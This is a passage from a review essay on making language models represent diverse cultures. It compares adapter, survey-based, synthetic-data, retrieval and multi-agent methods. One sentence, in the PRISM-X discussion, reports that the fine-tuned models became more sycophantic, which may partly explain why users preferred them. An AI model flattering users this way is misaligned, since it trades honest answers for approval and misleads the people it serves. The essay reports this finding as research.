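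Abdalla and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write the descriptions from examples in the training data, and added commands such as "Write like a German". They then used CulturalBench to test countries both on and off the list of 14. The easy version of the test is multiple choice. In the hard version, a model judges each of the four options true or false and must get all four right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

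| Method | Listed, easy | Listed, hard | Unlisted, easy | Unlisted, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 58.6 | 35.0 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Role-play prompt | 64.3 | 32.8 | 63.9 | 29.6 |
| Description in the prompt | 64.1 | 34.1 | 62.9 | 31.5 |
| One adapter shared by all countries | 66.2 | 28.3 | 64.9 | 29.1 |
| Zhyper, one-hot version | 70.3 | 40.6 | not possible | not possible |
| Zhyper, text version | 70.2 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 36.3 |

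Removing the list barely reduced performance on the listed countries and made the system usable for the others. On unlisted countries, the text version beat role-play by about 4 points on the easy test and 7 on the hard one, and it beat the shared adapter by about 3 and 7 points. The shared adapter learned from the same Reddit data but received no description, so the text version's lead over it is a fair estimate of what the descriptions contributed.

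The gain seems to depend on having trained the model to adjust itself to descriptions. There is little sign that descriptions help only because they contain facts about the country. Putting a description directly in the prompt worked slightly worse than role-play on the easy test and only about 2 points better on the hard one. The gain is therefore evidence that a fixed list was part of the problem. If the facts alone had produced it, it would have supported the scarcity explanation instead.

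A second experiment, with training on five regions (Latin America, Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Asia) and testing on two others, had more mixed results. For North America, the text version beat the shared adapter by 72% to 68% on the easy test and 53% to 46% on the hard one. For Oceania, it lost on both tests, by 69% to 77% and 34% to 38%. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that Oceania differs more from the training regions.

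That explanation is doubtful if most of the Oceania questions concern Australia and New Zealand, where the majority culture has much in common with Britain's. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The percentages fit a set of only 26 questions, and the gap on the easy test would then be two questions. Neither region is a good stand-in for an unlisted people with little text, since there is probably more English text about North America than about any other region.

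Dropping the list also hurt performance more in this experiment. On the hard test, the one-hot version beat the text version in all five training regions, by about 1 to 6 points. The forums represent only Reddit users, as Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge, and CulturalBench tests knowledge and customs, so none of these scores shows whether the system matches a country's opinions on divisive questions.

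### Choosing adapters by demographic profile

*CuMA* also replaces a list with a description, but it describes a person instead of a culture. It takes a survey respondent's profile, including age, gender, country, education, religion, ethnicity and employment, and turns it into a sentence such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A separate model converts that sentence into an embedding.

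The system has eight adapters, and nobody assigns any of them to a culture. For each token of text, a small network called a router receives the profile's embedding together with the language model's internal representation of the token. It gives each adapter a score, activates the two with the highest scores and combines their output:

h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

Here h is the representation entering a layer, W₀ is the layer's original weight matrix, BᵢAᵢ is adapter i and gᵢ is its share of the mix. The shares of the two chosen adapters add up to 1, and the other six shares are 0. During training, people who answer alike come to use similar adapters, which should prevent the averaging that the mean collapse theorem describes.

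The router did learn to treat value questions differently from other questions. On mathematics problems, demographic groups shared 76% of their adapters on average, compared with 18% on questions from the World Values Survey. When the developers plotted 65 countries by the adapters the router activated for each country's respondents, the clusters resembled those on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

An embedding can replace a list entry because similar descriptions have similar embeddings. The embedding of a profile that never occurred in training is still close to those of profiles that did, so the router sends it to the adapters they use. To test this, the developers held some profiles out of the training data. Using Qwen3-8B, CuMA chose the respondent's answer 50.6% of the time with full training and 48.1% of the time on held-out profiles. P-Tuning v2, which trains extra vectors that act like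 a prompt, fell from 45.0% to 30.5%, and an ordinary LoRA adapter fell from 40.1% to 32.4%.

Those figures are not strong evidence that the system can serve unlisted cultures, because the developers did not hold out whole countries. According to the paper's appendix, they divided the 65 countries into nine cultural clusters and randomly held out combinations of age, gender, education and similar attributes within each. The model had therefore trained on answers from other people in the same cluster and usually, it seems, from the same country. It might have trained on the answers of a 54-year-old Thai Buddhist woman before predicting those of a 55-year-old.

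This tests missing combinations, which is useful for mixed membership. A survey with 30 people per combination will leave many combinations empty, and CuMA can apparently fill them in from neighbouring combinations. The test doesn't measure what happens when an entire people is missing.

Even for combinations, the comparison with the other methods is hard to interpret. A 14-point drop on new profiles is surprising for a model trained on so many similar ones. On held-out profiles, P-Tuning did slightly worse than the untrained model did on the regular test (31.7%), so it may have memorised its training profiles, or the setup may have suited it badly. CuMA's small drop is more informative than its competitors' large ones.

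Accuracy was 32.2% with no demographic information in the prompt and no routing. It rose to 44.3% when the router received the profile's embedding and the prompt stayed generic. The country, religion and other facts in the profile can therefore guide the choice of adapters even when the prompt omits them, at least for the kinds of people in the training data.

The adapters still come from the listed countries' respondents. The developers acknowledge that eight may be too few for the world's cultures and that the datasets' coverage limits the system's performance. An Ankave profile would activate adapters trained entirely on other peoples' answers.

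### Holding out whole countries

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They trained models on World Values Survey answers from ten countries (Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and the United States) and tested them on eight others (Australia, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey and Vietnam).

Each prompt gives a model a survey question and a respondent's profile with 11 attributes. The model has to reason about how the profile bears on the question, consider each option and choose one. Reinforcement learning rewards it when its choice matches the respondent's answer. The model is meant to learn how religion, income or parenthood relates to values in ten countries and apply those relations elsewhere.

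Accuracy in the eight new countries rose by 16 points for the model with 0.6 billion weights, and by 11, 3 and 5 points for those with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. Zhu and colleagues report gains in every new country. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy rose from 36% to 49% in the original countries and from 37% to 48% in the new ones. Leaving a country off the training list made almost no difference to that model's accuracy there.

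Whether a country was in the training data made more difference to how well Llama predicted the spread of answers. The distance between its predictions and the real distribution fell by 0.044 in the training countries but by only 0.014 in the new ones. The model learned to pick a likely answer for Nigerians but learned little about how their answers vary.

Some of the gain in accuracy may also have little to do with culture. The training covers only 16 questions, and some have an answer that is popular almost everywhere. In most countries, for example, the great majority say family is "very important". A model that learned the most common answer to each question in the ten training countries would improve in the other eight without learning anything about them.

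A further test, on seven questions that weren't in the training data, supports this reading. Llama's accuracy rose only from 34% to 36%. Results for Zhu and colleagues' other models were uneven. In one analysis, accuracy on confidence in the courts rose by 13 points after training on confidence in the police, but accuracy on trust in strangers fell by 6 points after training on trust in people one knows. If the models had learned general relations between people's backgrounds and their values, their accuracy should have improved more reliably on new questions.

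Zhu and colleagues conclude that personal characteristics shared across cultures largely determine people's values, and matter more than country, but their experiment can't establish this because every prompt still names the country. The European results point the other way. Wightman and colleagues reweighted their respondents so that each country had roughly the same mix of religions, incomes, ages and other characteristics, and the gaps between countries in closeness to language models hardly shrank. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, because Wightman and colleagues measured closeness to models, and only in Europe. But a developer who used demographic profiles instead of countries would probably lose useful information.

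The way Zhu and colleagues prepared the data is a problem for mixed and divided groups, because it kept the model from learning about disagreement within a group. When respondents with the same profile answered a question differently, the researchers discarded those answers, about 9% of the total. They did this to find profiles whose members agree, but only a third of the data came from people who shared a profile with anyone else. Most of the remaining profiles described only one respondent, so they could not show whether a group agreed.

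A profile with fixed attributes is also a kind of list. The 11 attributes include religion and the language spoken at home, so a profile could identify a Kurdish speaker in Turkey. They don't include ethnicity, caste or clan. A people whose most important divisions are between clans would get an entry, but the profile would not show which clan a member belongs to.

### What a description needs from the model

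*DVMap* held Nigeria out of the fine-tuning, but Qwen and Llama had almost certainly learned a good deal about the country in pretraining, and the word "Nigeria" in the prompt was enough to bring out some of that knowledge. The same is true of the unlisted countries in *Zhyper*. These tests show that a method can serve a community its developer never listed, as long as the underlying model has already learned about it.

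The embedding is the weak point for a people with little text, because the model that produces it also learned the meanings of words from text. If "Ankave" rarely appeared in that text, the embedding of "an Ankave villager in Papua New Guinea" will depend almost entirely on "villager" and "Papua New Guinea". The Ankave would then get much the same adapter settings as every other people in the country, so a system with no list would still group them together, as a list does.

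A longer description could include more, such as how the Ankave settle quarrels. The model might interpret it by analogy with other peoples who have similar customs, but it would have to guess at whatever the description left out. Someone who knew the Ankave would also have to write the description, because a language model could only repeat what it had learned.

Researchers could test how much the name contributes by describing Nigeria's customs under an invented name, then giving the real name with no description, and comparing both results with those from the usual prompt. If accuracy fell sharply without the real name, the method would be relying on pretraining and would be of little use to a people who hardly appear in the training data. If the description worked nearly as well under the invented name, there would be more reason to try the method for the Ankave.

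The Kurds would make a better test of the listing explanation, because they have text but no entry on the list. Researchers could ask a model to answer as a Kurd from Erbil and then as an Iraqi, and see which answers came closer to those of people in Erbil. They would first have to interview people there themselves, because the World Values Survey's seventh wave had no interviews in Kurdish.

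## Remedies that make more of existing text

Collecting new text from a community takes time and money, so developers often first try to get more out of existing text. They can select or label the cultural parts of a training dataset, have a language model write extra training examples, put reference material in the prompt, or have several models answer as different cultures and combine the results. How much these methods can help a culture depends on what people have already written about it.

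### Selecting and marking cultural data

Because so little post-training data is cultural, further training on the cultural part alone might improve a model. Sahu and colleagues tested this on Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. They took 50,000 English prompts from Dolci, translated them into 66 other languages, and kept the examples that their tagger labelled as cultural, about 475,000 out of 3.1 million.

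The researchers also tried keeping all the data and adding markers, which are short labels for an example's type of cultural content, place, subject, task and language. In training, the markers came after the prompt and again before the answer. The researchers left them off half of the prompts, so the model had to learn to infer them. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya this way and compared it with the same model trained on the same data without markers.

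The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Test | What it covers | Further training on the cultural subset | Adding markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Etiquette | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Everyday knowledge | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | Reliance on stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU | General exam questions | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Training on the subset lowered mathematics scores by five points and produced almost no gains. Translation is probably one reason, since the 475,000 examples contain only about 7,000 different prompts, all originally in English, repeated across 67 languages. Sahu and colleagues point out that earlier projects did better with data that people had chosen for its cultural content, so filtering a general dataset may be a poor substitute.

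The markers look more successful, and the pattern fits the idea that they improve access to knowledge without adding any. Both models in that comparison had trained on the same text. The model with markers became better at judging etiquette but no better at recalling facts about everyday life. When it reads a story set in Korea, it can write the label "Korea" before answering, which may help it use something it had already learned.

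However, the eight-point gain comes from prompts in many languages with instructions to answer straight away. When the instructions were to reason first, the markers lowered the NormAd score from 68.6% to 64.7%. With English prompts, the markers raised the score by 2.8 points without reasoning and lowered it by 3.7 with reasoning. Reasoning might already lead a model to consider which country a story is about, which would make the marker unnecessary, but that doesn't explain why the markers lowered the scores.

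Some of the benefit may not be cultural. Sahu and colleagues also trained a version on only the English prompts. Without markers or reasoning, it scored 46.5% on stories from the Americas and 47.7% on stories from the Asia-Pacific region, and both scores were the same whether the questions were in English or in other languages. A model could produce this result by giving the same answer nearly every time. Markers raised its overall score to 60% or more, perhaps partly by making its answers depend on the question. The markers also covered subject and task as well as culture, so it is unclear which labels helped. Each figure comes from a single training run.

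A marker can help a model only if the model has already learned about the culture in question. African countries gained the least from markers of any region on NormAd (5.1 points, compared with 11.4 in Asia-Pacific) and still had the lowest score afterwards. On BLEnD questions in the local language, scores fell from 10.4% to 7.7% for Ethiopia and from 7.3% to 6.1% for Assam.

### Synthetic data and the risk of invented norms

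If a dataset contains too few examples about a culture, a developer can have a language model write more. CultureLLM (2024) starts from answers to the World Values Survey and has a model produce many reworded versions to train on. In CulturePark (2024), models play people from different cultures discussing questions like those in the survey, and the conversations become training data.

Both depend on a survey, so they can't start without respondents. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Mining*, looked for starting points in Wikipedia instead. Their method relies on embeddings, which are similar for articles about mathematics in different languages. An article about *jianghu*, a Chinese term for a social world with its own moral code, has no close counterpart in other languages. The method works in four steps:

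1. Remove entries such as dates and measurements, and keep articles that are typical of their topic and hang together as a text.
2. Sort the remaining articles from all languages into clusters by their embeddings.
3. Keep each cluster that has at least five articles, more than 80% of them in one language.
4. Give the most central terms of each cluster to a large language model, Qwen3-235B, and have it write questions and answers about them.

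Searching a million entries this way costs about $11, while having a language model pick out the cultural ones costs about $1,750. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 of the resulting examples. The table compares the fine-tuned model's scores with those of CultureLLM and CultureBank, the collection of descriptions from online communities that supplied the continent-level community models.

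| Training data added | CulturalBench, hard | CultureScope | SAGE | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 80.6 | 93.2 | 77.1 |
| CultureLLM | 39.0 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 74.8 |
| CultureBank | 40.1 | 82.6 | 96.2 | 77.8 |
| C-Mining | 40.8 | 82.7 | 96.6 | 80.9 |

CultureScope covers English-, Chinese- and Spanish-speaking cultures, and SAGE tests how well a model applies norms in complicated situations. The BLEnD scores are much higher than Tiny Aya's because this version of the test is multiple choice.

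CultureLLM improved one score and lowered the other three. Survey answers about values may be the wrong material for tests of knowledge and customs. CultureBank, which contains what people wrote about their own and other cultures, came within a point of C-Mining on every test except BLEnD.

More synthetic text is not enough by itself, because the choice of starting terms matters too. Zeng and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on examples written from random Wikipedia terms. Its score on the hard version of CulturalBench fell by 1.3 points and its BLEnD score by 1.5, although the other two scores rose slightly. When the terms came from C-Mining, all four scores rose by 2.3 to 3.2 points.

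The evidence on CulturePark is weaker. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measured how often answers contained at least one cultural error, such as a stereotype or a norm applied in the wrong setting. The rate was 36.4% for CulturePark and 41.2% for CultureLLM, compared with 54.9% for Qwen3-8B, a general model. But the test is entirely in English, GPT-4.1 wrote its reference answers, and the scoring relied heavily on automated judges. About half of its 1,500 questions are in two festival categories. Some averages also differ between the paper's text and its results table.

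The generator supplies most of the content, whatever the starting terms. Qwen3-235B could write good questions about *jianghu* because it had learned about *jianghu* from Chinese text. Zeng and colleagues describe their gains as activating cultural knowledge dormant in the model. If asked, a generator that had learned nothing about the Ankave would still write fluent questions and answers about Ankave weddings, but it would have to invent the customs or take them from another people.

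Automatic checks are unlikely to catch invented customs. Kashyap and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model judge whether each of GPT-4.1's answers was factually correct. A judge can recognise a false statement about Diwali if it has learned about Diwali, but it has nothing to compare an invented Ankave custom with. The custom would pass the check and become training data. The trained model might then state it more confidently than before, and other developers might later collect its answers from the web as text about the Ankave.

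Another problem with C-Mining is that embeddings are less accurate for languages with little text. An article about photosynthesis in one of these languages might end up far from the English article on the subject, and the method would then mistake it for cultural content. Zeng and colleagues had native speakers rate the selected terms in English, German, Japanese, Chinese, French and Spanish, which all have large Wikipedias, so their check could not reveal this error. The method also sorts by language, so it would include K'iche' customs described in Spanish in the Spanish material.

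### Putting facts in the prompt

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and supply facts when a user asks a question, usually through retrieval. A program splits reference documents into passages, finds those whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. Unlike a synthetic dataset, retrieval lets a user check an answer against the passage it came from.

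Some results from earlier sections suggest that giving a model information about a culture could work. Short statements of people's values improved predictions for Ghana more than for Britain, and a few survey answers chosen for their usefulness helped with Nigeria. Adding a description of a country to the prompt did little in the *Zhyper* experiments, but GPT-4.1 mini had written those descriptions, so they may have contained little that the tested model had not already learned. A proper test would use a description that no language model could have written.

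Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could learn to translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. There is almost no Kalamang on the web, so the models had to rely on these materials. The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the characters match those of a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

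A model can therefore learn something substantial from one book. Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the book's grammatical explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. If the same is true of customs, a chapter on the principles of Ankave dispute settlement might help a model less than an account of twenty quarrels and how each one ended. The most useful source would probably state a rule and then show people following it, bending it and arguing about it.

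Culture may be harder to learn this way than translation. A translator can often look up each word and copy the pattern of a similar sentence, but a request for advice about a quarrel may describe a situation the book doesn't cover. Translations are also easier to score. Nobody has published a comparable experiment in which models answer questions about a people's values from a single ethnography and members of that people judge the answers.

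Retrieval may miss the right passage when a culture is rare. A user might ask about lending money to a cousin, while the relevant pages cover obligations to a mother's brother and use a local word for the gift. If there is only one book, a developer can skip the search and put the whole text in the prompt. A book of 150,000 words is roughly 200,000 tokens, which many current models can accept, although each question then costs more to answer.

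### Agents that play different cultures

Some developers divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Many Shores*, built a system with 20 "experts", each for a different country. The system compares the user's profile and the topic of the question with a description of each expert, consults up to five of the closest matches, and combines their replies into a short answer.

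All 20 experts are the same model, IBM's Granite 3.3, with different prompts. According to the abstract, the researchers used soft prompt tuning, which trains the numbers that represent a prompt, but according to the discussion, they used prompt engineering, which means writing prompts by hand. If the prompts were handwritten, the system is a set of personas with a method for choosing among them.

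Feng and colleagues report that cultural alignment rose from 0.208 to 0.820. Their score is the share of replies that come from countries on a list of relevant regions that the system itself draws up. It therefore measures whether the system consulted experts from the regions it listed, and a system could score 1.0 even if every expert misdescribed its country. The baseline gave a single reply, which almost never represented a particular country, so it could hardly score well.

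One test question was about how much it matters if neighbours are drug addicts. The system's answer contrasted changing attitudes in the United States with an emphasis on harmony and privacy in Vietnam, Thailand and China. The question comes from the World Values Survey, which has answers from people in all four countries, but none of the published scores are based on comparing the system's answers with theirs.

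When no expert is close enough to the user, the system groups the experts into clusters and uses the cluster nearest to the user's profile. None of the 20 countries is in the Pacific, so an Ankave user would probably get the experts for Indonesia and the Philippines. By design, the system substitutes a neighbouring culture's answer when the user's own culture has no expert.

Consulting several agents helps only if they differ in the ways that people from the cultures they represent do. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey five times, once each as someone from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The researchers then measured the average distance between the five sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

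The most common human answers in the five countries were 44.1 points apart. The most varied model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36.1, and GPT-5.4 reached only 25.1. Some of the models' variety was chance, because their answers change from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues estimated that this randomness alone could produce a distance of 7 to 15 points.

The human figure may exaggerate the differences between countries. If one country splits 51 to 49 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 49 to 51, their most common answers are opposites even though their opinions are almost the same. But the prompts also called for typical answers, so a model that had learned each country's typical view should have come close to the human figure.

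Letting the agents see one another's answers made them more alike. After one round, the average distance between their answers had fallen by 1.3 points in the models tested, and further rounds did not restore it. The answers usually moved slightly closer to those of the countries they represented, so the discussion wasn't purely harmful. But a drift toward agreement is worst for an agent with an unusual view, and a small people's agent would disagree with the others most often about that people's most distinctive customs.

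Using different models for different countries helped a little. Xu and colleagues calculated how varied the answers would be for all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries. The best assignment's answers were only 1.7 points more varied than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and still well short of the human figure. The gap grew as they added more countries. Variety also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were more varied than other models' but matched the countries' own answers less closely.

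### What one good book could do

The Ankave are a useful test case because the French anthropologists Pascale Bonnemère and Pierre Lemonnier have lived among them and published book-length studies of their rituals, family life and beliefs. No comparable studies of the Sentinelese exist, so none of these remedies could help a model represent them.

Putting such a book in the prompt is the remedy most likely to work for the Ankave, because it needs no survey or training, and the model needs no earlier knowledge of them. The Kalamang experiments suggest that a model would learn a good deal from the book, especially from the cases it describes. The model might still fall back on stereotypes about matters the book doesn't cover, so a developer should instruct it to say when the book gives no answer.

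Synthetic data could also help if the generator worked from the book. Without the book, it would only add invented customs to the training data. A developer could have the generator turn each passage into questions and answers and record which passage each answer came from, so that a person could check a sample. Training on this data would avoid sending the whole book with every question, and might provide enough repetition for a model to retain the content. An adapter built from a description could start from the same book.

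C-Mining would not find the Ankave because it looks for groups of Wikipedia articles in a language of their own, and the anthropologists' books are in French and English. Selecting cultural data would not help much, since an instruction dataset is unlikely to contain any examples about the Ankave. A developer could label the book's text "Ankave", but the label would only help a model retrieve what it has retained from the text.

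A system of cooperating agents could include an Ankave expert with the book in its prompt. The system would do about as well as a single model with the same book, provided the final step did not dilute that expert's reply with those of four other experts.

Even a good ethnography gives little help with distributional pluralism. It may explain how the Ankave usually settle a quarrel and describe people who objected, but it rarely reports what share of the Ankave would agree with a given statement. It also describes the years in which the anthropologists did their fieldwork, so a model that relied on it could mistake the views of an older generation for those of young Ankave today.

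## Remedies that gather new data from the communities

Even a good ethnography can't replace data from the Ankave themselves, including what they think and how they would want a chatbot to answer them. Researchers have gathered such data from other groups by having people write sample prompts and answers, rate a model's replies, answer surveys or record their speech.

### Writing and rating answers

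Aya is the best-known collection of prompts and answers that volunteers wrote in their own languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how fluent speakers wrote new examples, corrected existing ones (including machine translations) and rated one another's work. They produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Telugu speakers added as many poems as they could find in a traditional form called sathakam, and some contributors wrote examples with their grandparents.

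How much data each language received depended on who volunteered. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs, while Kurdish has the fewest, at 79. The Kurdish pairs are in the Latin alphabet, so they are presumably in Kurmanji and of little use to Central Kurdish speakers in Erbil. One person wrote all the Zulu pairs, and another wrote all the Sindhi ones. Work on Burmese began with 35 volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

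Even when people supply data, a developer may not use it. Wolof speakers contributed enough pairs for the dataset, but *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the developers had to exclude Wolof and trained on the other 64 languages. This was probably because the older model they started from didn't cover Wolof.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings of language models' replies to profiles of the people who gave them. The 1,500 participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Each then held about six conversations with language models, some on any subject, others on their values or on matters that divide their community. In each conversation, they scored up to four opening replies on a slider. Developers can use the profiles to select or reweight ratings by group, but some groups are very small. Among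 PRISM's participants, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) counts nine from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants to test whether their ratings had improved a model. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, one had a description of the user in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together, and one had also learned from that person's own ratings. People preferred the two fine-tuned models, but training on individual ratings added little.

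The fine-tuned models had also become more sycophantic, which may explain some of their appeal. The judges were the same people whose ratings had trained the models, so the result doesn't show that pooled ratings would help a people who supplied none.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. Its overall ranking of the four models was similar to the participants', but it predicted individual judgments poorly and its conversations covered different topics from theirs. Simulated people are therefore a poor substitute for real ones, even in countries with plenty of text.

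### Turning survey answers into training data

PLURAL uses answers that people have already given. Its source is the combined data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, with 156,658 respondents. Agarwal and colleagues convert the answers in four steps:

1. Sort the questions into 59 groups and keep the 41 that ask how people should behave or what they should aim for.
2. Choose 100 respondents per country whose mix of sex, age and education matches the national one.
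3. Give a language model one respondent's profile and answers to one group of questions, and have it write five everyday dilemmas. Each comes with one answer that fits the respondent's values and one that conflicts with them.
4. Have a language model expand both answers to the length of an ordinary chatbot reply.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred answer advises against it. The first release covers 20 of the 92 countries surveyed, including Brazil, China, Kyrgyzstan, Sweden and Zimbabwe, and is entirely in English. Agarwal and colleagues report that it has about 500,000 examples, but multiplying five examples by 41 groups and 2,000 respondents gives only 410,000.

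The conversion preserved most of the differences between countries. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated examples. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate adapter on Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 examples per country. To test the models automatically, they had each one respond to 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of more than 17,000 middle managers that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness. GPT-5 Mini placed each reply on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each model's averages with its country's scores.

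Average error fell in all five countries, by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India), whereas naming the country in the prompt reduced it by 6% at most. With two Qwen models, which were tested only on Brazil, error fell by 6% to 7%. Scores for gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this may be because matching some countries would require answers that conflict with the model's safety training.

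A second comparison suggests that the survey answers mattered. The researchers generated 5,000 Indian examples from PersonaHub, a collection of invented character descriptions, and trained on those instead. Error fell by 7%, compared with 18% for 5,000 examples based on real Indian respondents. The invented characters may also have led to dilemmas on less relevant topics, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of real answers.

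In the human evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the reply in each pair that was more typical of their country's values. They preferred the PLURAL model to the unmodified one 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil could be due to chance. They preferred the PLURAL model to one trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

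The evaluators saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so their preference may be weaker on ordinary questions. They were also mostly young men in India and Brazil. The recruitment website had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the evaluation there.

The adapted models remained much more alike than the countries they represent. On the GLOBE scale, the five countries are 0.494 points apart on average, but the five models trained with DPO were 0.089 apart, or 18% of that distance. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers preserved 23% of the distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that DPO loses some of the differences between countries in the data.

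It is unclear how much of the improvement was specific to each country. The Indian model's average error fell from 1.30 to 0.94, which is still nearly twice the average distance between two of the countries. Training may have moved all five models in a similar direction, away from a default that was far from every country. Some of the remaining error may come from comparing a judge's scores for chatbot replies with managers' survey scores. A better test would compare the Japanese model's scores with India's. If its error were almost as low as the Indian model's, most of the gain would not be specific to India.

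### Sri Lanka and the PlurVA shared task

Researchers can also run a new survey in one country. For *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), 205 Sri Lankans answered an online questionnaire in Sinhala, Tamil or English about 51 possible values. The researchers kept the 40 that more than half of the respondents endorsed. They then used GPT-5 Mini to find situations involving those values in Sri Lankan news articles and turn them into about 150,000 short examples, which they translated into Sinhala with Google Translate. Nearly all the text therefore came from news articles and a language model rather than from the respondents.

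The researchers trained three models on 120,000 of these examples plus 50,000 general Sinhala instructions. They tested the models on 1,000 questions, each asking which of two statements was justifiable. The table gives the percentages.

| Model and training method | Overall accuracy, before → after | Sinhala accuracy, before → after | Unusable answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights | 61.0 → 86.3 | 49.1 → 80.1 | 18.2 → 0.0 |
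| Qwen3.5-4B, adapter | 61.0 → 79.0 | 49.1 → 84.1 | 18.2 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, adapter | 64.5 → 73.6 | 56.3 → 73.5 | 13.8 → 1.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, adapter | 73.4 → 56.9 | 65.5 → 40.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Much of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable answer to 14% of the questions. About 75% of its usable answers were right both before and after training. For Qwen3.5-4B, that share rose from 75% to 86% when the researchers updated all its weights, so the smaller model did become better at the task itself.

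Aya Expanse got worse, although it wrote the best English explanations of Sri Lankan values in a separate test. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that their training settings didn't suit the model, and that practice in writing explanations didn't carry over to choosing between statements.

The test may also contain little that is distinctively Sri Lankan. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% without this training, and mentioning Sri Lanka in the prompt made little difference. Nearly half the questions came from a general Sinhala knowledge test.

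The organisers of the 2026 PlurVA-LLM shared task, a competition on pluralistic alignment, gave entrants 203 Sri Lankan questions from this project, 790 Chinese questions and 366 Indonesian questions for training. For their entry, described in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained one adapter on all three sets.

| Country | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Final system |
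|---|---|---|
| China | 50.0% | 78.5% |
| Indonesia | 66.2% | 71.5% |
| Sri Lanka | 75.6% | 91.6% |

The differences are only rough estimates of the gains, because the untrained scores seem to come from much smaller sets of questions, perhaps as few as 41 for Sri Lanka.

The Sri Lankan score rose partly for reasons unrelated to Sri Lanka. Training on all three countries instead of Sri Lanka alone raised it from 83.4% to 87.3%, and adding 85 Sinhala questions raised it to 89.0%. Adjusting how confident the model had to be before accepting a statement then raised it to 91.6%. This adjustment raised the score more than the extra questions did, although it gave the model no new information about the country.

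### National and community-run projects

Governments can gather data on a larger scale. India launched BharatGen in 2024 to build models for the country's languages. According to Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture*, its Param 1 model has 2.9 billion weights, covers 19 Indian language varieties and takes 25% of its training data from Indian languages. The article puts the usual share in large mainstream models at about 0.01%. It reports no tests of whether Param 1's answers are closer to Indian opinion, and the earlier tests of Indian models showed that training on more text in Indian languages doesn't guarantee this.

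The article also describes Masakhane, a network of more than 1,000 people from 30 African countries that puts local communities in charge of research on their languages. It gives no results for Masakhane either.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, organised a campaign in which about 2,500 people read Māori phrases aloud, producing about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to build a speech recogniser, which it says transcribes Māori with about 92% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure whether a model represents Māori values, but a good recogniser can turn decades of radio archives into text.

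Reading phrases aloud works only if people read the language. For a language that people seldom write, one speaker can tell a story or describe a quarrel, and a second can then repeat it slowly and translate it aloud into a more widely used language. Linguists have recorded languages this way in Papua New Guinea, where the second speaker might translate into Tok Pisin, a national language. At 150 words a minute, 100 hours of Ankave conversation would contain about 900,000 words. Transcribing it would take many times longer than recording it.

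### What one more community would cost

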